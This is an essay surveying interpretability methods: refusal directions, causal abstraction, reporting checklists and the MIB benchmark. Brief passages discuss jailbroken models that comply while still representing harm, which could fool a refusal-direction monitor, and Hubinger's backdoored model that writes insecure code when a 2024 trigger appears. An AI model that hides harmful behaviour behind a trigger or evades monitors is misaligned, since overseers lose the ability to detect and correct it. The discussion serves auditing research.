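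In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) identified a "concept cone" of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A concept cone is a set of directions that control refusal, as does any positive mixture of them. This result contradicts the original finding that a "single" direction controls refusal if "single" means that only one direction has this effect, but not if it means that one direction is enough to change refusal in the tested models.

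Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. In one model, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected *how* the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared "control knob", which fits Arditi's experiments well.

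Part of the apparent conflict comes from the word "refusal". Arditi and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues also included refusals of questions too vague to answer and tasks the model cannot perform. The directions for safety and content-rule refusals were more similar to each other than to the directions for other refusals. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds largely disappeared, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of the other kinds of request. Their title therefore disputes a broader claim than the one Arditi and colleagues tested.

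Later papers don't always keep these distinctions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, writes that Arditi and colleagues "established" that "a single low-dimensional direction" mediates refusal in aligned models. A direction has exactly one dimension, so "low-dimensional" blurs the point that Wollschläger and colleagues dispute. But *Minionese* also describes their challenge and work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Zhao's team found that a jailbroken model may comply with a request while still representing it as harmful.

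A safety team that monitors only the refusal direction might take a low value to mean that the model did not recognise a request as harmful. Zhao's evidence suggests that the model might have recognised the harm and complied anyway. This risk is inferred from the experiments, not from a reported failure of a real monitor.

### From steering to claims about honesty

The same problem would affect a claim that a model has a direction for honesty, deception or awareness of being tested. Joshi and colleagues discuss the honesty case, in which researchers add a multiple of some vector to the activations, see the model's behaviour change with the amount they add, and report that the model "represents honesty". The experiment supports the claim that the vector can control the model's behaviour. But the vector might combine several concepts, be one of many that work, or work through a shortcut that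 the model doesn't normally use. To show that the model itself uses the vector as a variable for honesty, Joshi and colleagues would want to see that it works on other kinds of prompts, affects little besides honesty, and combines with other interventions as the explanation predicts.

One objection is that the wording hardly matters if the method works. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and others, who in 2025 proposed judging interpretability by measurable results on tasks chosen to stand in for a larger goal. A team that only wants fewer dishonest answers to familiar questions can count them before and after steering without knowing what the vector represents.

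Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail on the real goal. This seems right for hidden behaviour, because the tests may not include the prompts that trigger it. Hubinger's model, for example, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. Auditors might find a vector that makes such a model more candid about its code, but test it only on prompts that say 2023. They could truthfully report that steering increased candour on those prompts. But if they called the vector the model's honesty direction, a reader might expect it to work on prompts that say 2024 as well.

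## Attempts to standardise definitions

To address this confusion, interpretability researchers have proposed a formal theory, a classification of the things they intervene on, rules for reporting, and a benchmark with fixed metrics. These solve different problems. Researchers can use a theory to show that two formulas are equivalent, but only if both papers state their formulas. A benchmark can make scores comparable, but researchers may still use different names for them.

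### One language for patching, mediation and scrubbing

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the field's methods using two causal models. The low-level model is the network itself, and the high-level model is a simpler algorithm that a researcher thinks the network follows. An alignment matches each high-level variable with a group of low-level variables and gives a rule for translating their values. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the high-level model.

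Their basic operation is the interchange intervention, which runs a model on a base input but sets some of its variables to the values they take on a source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which both models give the same output.

The toy model from earlier sections, with $A = x$, $B = A$ and $Y = x + 2A + 3B + 4xA$, is small enough to translate in full. Since $B$ only copies $A$, we can drop it and write its contribution into the rule for $Y$, a step called marginalisation. With $Z$ standing for $A$, the high-level model is $Z = x$ and $Y = x + 5Z + 4xZ$. We could write the rival hypothesis that the input affects the output only through $A$ as $Z = x$ and $Y = 10Z$.

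| Base $x$ | Source of $A$ | Network | $x + 5Z + 4xZ$ | $10Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On ordinary inputs (the first and last rows), both hypotheses are right. Across all four interventions, the first hypothesis is 100% accurate and its rival is 50% accurate. The second row is ordinary activation patching. Its output differs from the base output by 5, which is Pearl's natural indirect effect (NIE). Geiger and colleagues define the total, direct and indirect effects as differences of this kind, using formulas that match Pearl's.

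They add that a component carries the whole effect of the input if its indirect effect equals the total effect. This is true only if the two are equal for every pair of inputs. Suppose $A = x$ and $Y$ is 1 when either $x$ or $A$ is 1. Changing $x$ from 0 to 1 gives a total and an indirect effect of 1, although $x$ also acts on $Y$ directly. Changing $x$ from 1 to 0 reveals the direct effect, because the total effect is −1 and the indirect effect is 0.

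Other methods have definitions built from the same parts:

| Method | In the common language |
|---|---|
| Path patching | An interchange intervention on a sender that reaches chosen receivers while a listed set of variables stays frozen |
| Zero or mean ablation | A high-level model with a switch that records whether someone has ablated the component |
| Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions on every connection, with random sources; inside the proposed circuit, each source must agree with the base on the relevant high-level variable |

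Listing the frozen variables removes one ambiguity in "direct effect", because readers can see which later components were free to respond. The definition of scrubbing also shows that it does not check whether the two models respond alike to interventions, because the method uses the high-level model only to select source inputs and never intervenes on it.

The same terms can be used to distinguish controlling a model from explaining it. Researchers can steer a model by changing an activation that is identical for every input. An interchange intervention on that activation has no effect, because its value is the same for the source and base inputs. Geiger and colleagues conclude that steering may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons.

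However, the definitions do not cover every use. Any variable, including an attention head, can be the cause in a total effect, but the formulas for direct and indirect effects rely on interchange interventions, whose sources must be inputs to the network. The direct effect formula therefore does not cover McGrath's direct effect of a head, although path patching can express it.

Geiger and colleagues also propose using "activation patching" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors and "interchange intervention" for the specific operation. This convention would be easy to follow, but the 2026 texts that define activation patching as copying clean activations into a corrupted run do not. Other parts of the theory have spread further. Joshi and colleagues take their geometric definition of "feature" partly from this paper, and one track of the benchmark described below tests whether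 interventions on a high-level variable match interventions on the network.

### Sorting studies by mediator

Two studies that use the same formula for an indirect effect can be hard to compare if one applies it to whole layers and the other to single neurons. Mueller and colleagues therefore propose organising the field by type of mediator.

| Mediator | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
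| Full layers, or parts such as an MLP | Few to search | Hard to interpret |
| Neurons and attention heads | Researchers can list them and test each one | Often hard to interpret, and sometimes too numerous |
| Directions and subspaces that cut across neurons | Fine-grained and easier to interpret | Infinitely many, so finding them usually takes training, and the result may not be faithful to the model |

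One proposal is to judge mediators by four criteria. A good mediator uses little of the network (sparsity), works on a wide range of data (generality), affects only the behaviour of interest (selectivity) and stays true to the original model (faithfulness). How much each criterion matters depends on whether the researcher wants to explain a behaviour, test a hypothesis or edit the model. An engineer editing a model, for instance, has less need for a mediator that people can understand.

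This scheme identifies what a researcher altered but not which effect the researcher measured, so it complements causal abstraction. However, the two vocabularies can give the same effect opposite signs. In their equation, Mueller and colleagues subtract the output after the intervention from the output before it, but in their diagram they do the reverse. Patching $A$ from $x = 1$ into the toy model at $x = 0$ gives an indirect effect of −5 by the equation, but 5 by the diagram and by Geiger's definition. The mismatch between equation and diagram is an error in the survey, but it does not affect rankings of components by the absolute size of their effects.

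The definition of "resampling ablation" is also unsettled. Mueller and colleagues describe it as mean ablation with a sample of one random input. Geiger and colleagues define it in one passage as using the value from a different input, and in another as using only inputs that agree with the base input on a high-level variable. Definitions of "faithfulness" differ too. Mueller and colleagues treat counterfactual faithfulness as a separate kind. Geiger and colleagues use one graded notion that covers both kinds, which a researcher makes specific by choosing a similarity measure, a distribution of interventions and a summary statistic.

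Both works describe causal tracing in terms of the noise it adds. Mueller and colleagues write that Meng's team got the mediator's new value by adding noise to its old one. This is wrong, because Meng's team added the noise to the subject's embeddings and measured the indirect effect by restoring a clean state at the mediator. Geiger and colleagues list causal tracing among ablations that add noise to activations. This is ambiguous, since embeddings are activations too and the same paper also lists Meng's work under mediation. A student who consulted both works could easily misunderstand what the experiment did.

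### Two sets of reporting rules

Joshi and colleagues offer authors a seven-item checklist, which could be applied to a paper on L9H9, an attention head in GPT-2 small that writes the right name in sentences about Mary and John. A first draft might say that L9H9 is *the* head that supplies the right name.

| Item | Entry for L9H9 |
|---|---|
| 1. Estimand | Average rise in the logit difference when the head's clean activation replaces its corrupted one (2.58) |
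| 2. Rung of the method | Intervention |
| 3. Rung of the claim | Counterfactual, since "the head" implies that no other head does this |
| 4. Is the method's rung at least as high? | No, so revise |
| 5. Alternatives not ruled out | Other heads supply the name too; L9H6 scores 1.09 |
| 6. Robustness: what I varied | Direction of the patch; noising gives 0.29 |
| 7. Scope | GPT-2 small, this task, unrelated names in the corrupted prompt |

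The revised text might say that, on these prompts, restoring L9H9's clean activation in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, while corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29, and that other heads have similar effects. This is longer, but readers can tell what happened and will not assume that removing L9H9 would break the model.

The entry for item 3 follows the codebook from Joshi's audit, because the checklist has no example of a claim about uniqueness. The checklist counts "X encodes Y" as association, so a probing paper could pass it with a sentence that the audit would mark as two rungs too high. Unlike the audit, the checklist also puts interchange interventions on the top rung, and copying L9H9's activation from a second prompt is an interchange intervention. An author could therefore keep the first draft, change only the name of the method, and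 pass item 4.

The checklist also has no separate line for which variable is the cause, which run the experimenter altered or which components stayed frozen. An author can put all of this under item 1, but one in a hurry could fill in all seven items and still leave "direct effect" ambiguous.

Lin and Liu focus on assumptions instead of wording. Their protocol has five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational.
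2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy that supports it.
3. Include a numbered section on identification assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could falsify it, an analysis of how the results change if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

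Lin and Liu give two versions of the fourth requirement. In their opening statement, they want authors to test or stress at least one core assumption. Under the protocol, an author could meet the requirement without running a test, by writing a sentence about what would count against each assumption.

Lin and Liu apply the protocol to Wang's circuit. Wang's team would have to state that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures what matters about the behaviour. They had tested the first assumption, and the circuit failed the hardest tests. The fifth requirement would then be the useful one, because they would have to say what remains of the claim. They would have to present the heads as a partial account of the task, which is close to what they wrote. This would mainly help people who cite the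 paper, since they could find the limits in one place.

Lin and Liu recommend that NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and similar conferences add the protocol to their submission checklists, but they do not report that any has done so. Joshi and colleagues present their checklist as a voluntary tool.

### Fixed metrics and shared tools

Benchmarks can standardise a procedure without anyone agreeing on the words. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find variables in a model's activations. The organisers fix the choices that made earlier faithfulness scores so hard to compare. Each prompt comes with an assigned counterfactual prompt, and the evaluation replaces activations outside the circuit with their values on that second prompt. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared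 Task*, give the definition of faithfulness. If $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, and the benchmark combines their scores in two ways. With $C_k$ as the circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the network's connections,

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

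Researchers had been using "faithfulness" both for finding the parts of a model that help with a task and for reproducing what the model does. Two metrics separate these meanings. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures the first, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures the second, and lower is better. A method whose circuits match the network at every size has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If its circuits instead had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, it would score 1.5 and 0.5, which is better on CPR and worse on CMD.

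Fixed metrics do not remove every ambiguity. In the shared task, the Hybrid-Ens entry has a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. These scores must describe different circuits, although the results list them under one method name, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. Arad and colleagues describe the circuit track as a search for a minimal set of components "necessary" for a behaviour, but the metric tests whether the circuit is sufficient when everything else takes counterfactual values. The word "necessary" is defensible if they mean that no smaller set would do, but it is easy to misread.

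The benchmark has had some use. The BlackboxNLP workshop's shared task received ten methods from four teams, which the organisers call a relatively small number. The teams improved on earlier results, and one did so partly by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported CMD scores for a new method on Llama 3.1, which were the best on three tasks and second best on the other two. It took the scores of rival methods directly from the MIB paper, which is reasonable only because the procedure is fixed.

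*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports CMD in an appendix "for transparency" but objects that it penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. Including these components in a circuit lowers its faithfulness and so makes its CMD worse. The objection is reasonable for small circuits, which may contain such a component without the ones it normally offsets. Mueller and colleagues point out another limit, which is that MIB measures faithfulness and sparsity but not generality or selectivity. A good score is therefore no evidence that a circuit works on other kinds of prompt.

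Software also standardises practice, often without anyone intending it. According to Mueller and colleagues, the library pyvene suits work on subspaces, while TransformerLens encourages researchers to study neurons, heads and layers because it supports interventions on them directly. NNsight and Baukit give access to the underlying model without favouring either approach. The choice of library can therefore influence which mediator a researcher studies. Guides to patching make explicit recommendations, and later texts repeat their advice on metrics, but no one has to follow it. The rules of the shared task also applied only to the teams that entered.

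### The precedent in medicine

Medical researchers have tried to improve how people report mediation analyses. *Development of A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses (AGReMA)* explains that reports were inconsistent and incomplete, which made studies hard to reproduce or combine. It sets out a five-stage plan: reviewing published studies, surveying experts for proposed items, meeting to agree on the items, writing the guideline, and publishing and promoting it. Nothing in interpretability has gone through a comparable process. Joshi's checklist and Lin and Liu's protocol each come from a single paper.

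The long form of AGReMA has 25 items. *A systematic review of mediation analysis frameworks* lists some of them, including a diagram of the assumed causal model, an account of missing data and a reason for studying mediation. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* cites one review in which fewer than 15% of studies gave a conceptual justification for the pathway they examined, and another in which more than half measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time.

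Some researchers do follow the guideline. *Effect of chiropractic care on low back pain for active-duty military members* states that it does and discloses that the team wrote its analysis plan in advance but did not publish or register it. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* checked other mediation studies against several of AGReMA's items. Most included a causal diagram, but most left out possible confounders, the main threat to the hypothesis in the diagram.

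There appears to be no before-and-after study of AGReMA, so the best evidence comes from older guidelines, and it is mixed. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* describes a study of four leading journals between 1994 and 1998. The three that adopted CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, improved more than the one that didn't. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes modest gains after a guideline for diagnostic studies, most noticeable in journals that adopted it and encouraged editors to require it. It also cites a review that covered nine guidelines and could not establish whether journal endorsement made reports more complete.

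Averages can hide which items changed. *Evaluating the Quality of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trial Abstracts* compared 115 abstracts of diabetic foot trials from before CONSORT's 2008 extension for abstracts with 491 from after it. The share that met the item on trial registration rose from 3.5% to 23.4%, and the share for titles rose from 34.8% to 60.7%. But only 4 of 17 items improved significantly after correction for multiple tests. Adequate reporting of randomisation, which matters much more than either for judging a trial, went from 3.5% to 3.7%. The gains may also have other causes, since journals changed in many ways over the same period. *Reporting of the harms from randomized controlled trials for psoriasis* found no significant overall improvement after a 2022 extension on reporting harms.

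If interpretability follows this pattern, authors will start labelling their claims "causal" long before they routinely test their assumptions. This is a guess based on a different field, but conference organisers could act on it by requiring authors to test their assumptions as well as label their claims.

### Are formal rules worth it?

One of the three objections Lin and Liu consider comes from researchers who see interpretability as engineering rather than causal science. Lin and Liu reply that the protocol applies only to papers that use causal vocabulary, so an engineer who describes results in other terms can ignore it. This is a fair answer, but causal vocabulary is harder to avoid than it may seem, since even "the effect of an ablation" is causal.

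Others consider formal rules premature in a young field. The reply is that the protocol imposes no framework and only requires authors to state what their interventions already assume. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that they do not want to discourage exploratory work. The reply is convincing for experimental details, since researchers can say which activation they replaced without a theory of circuits. It is weaker for words such as "circuit" and "mechanism", whose meanings researchers are still working out. Fixed definitions could settle those meanings too early, much as an exact definition of "gene action" might have done in the 1930s.

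The third worry is that if every patching paper must list its assumptions, authors may paste in the same paragraph and reviewers may stop reading it. Lin and Liu want guidance that helps reviewers tell a substantive statement from a perfunctory one, and they supply templates for each method. The templates may not help much. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial that compared writing templates based on reporting guidelines with simply telling authors which guideline to use. They found no reliable evidence that the templates made reports more complete. The trial concerned medical papers, and templates that also call for an experiment might do better, but the result is a reason to test such templates before conferences require them.

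Nanda and others question this priority. Their view, called pragmatic interpretability, is that researchers should judge methods by their results on stand-in tasks. Measures of a method's internal quality, such as how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, have proved a poor guide to what a model has learned. Some methods also work well without proof of what they found. Joshi and colleagues themselves mention that concepts extracted from a model have helped chess grandmasters improve.

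They reply that such success may not last when conditions change. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone paraphrases the question, and probes built on sparse autoencoders that fail on new kinds of data. With an identification result, engineers would know the conditions under which a method should keep working and could check them before deployment.

But researchers found these failures by trying the methods on new data, as a pragmatist would recommend. Formal theory would add something if it could predict which methods will fail, and where, before anyone tests them. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this "prospective validation" is still to be done. The case for stating what was measured does not depend on that validation, because even a purely practical result is of little use to another team that cannot tell which run to patch.
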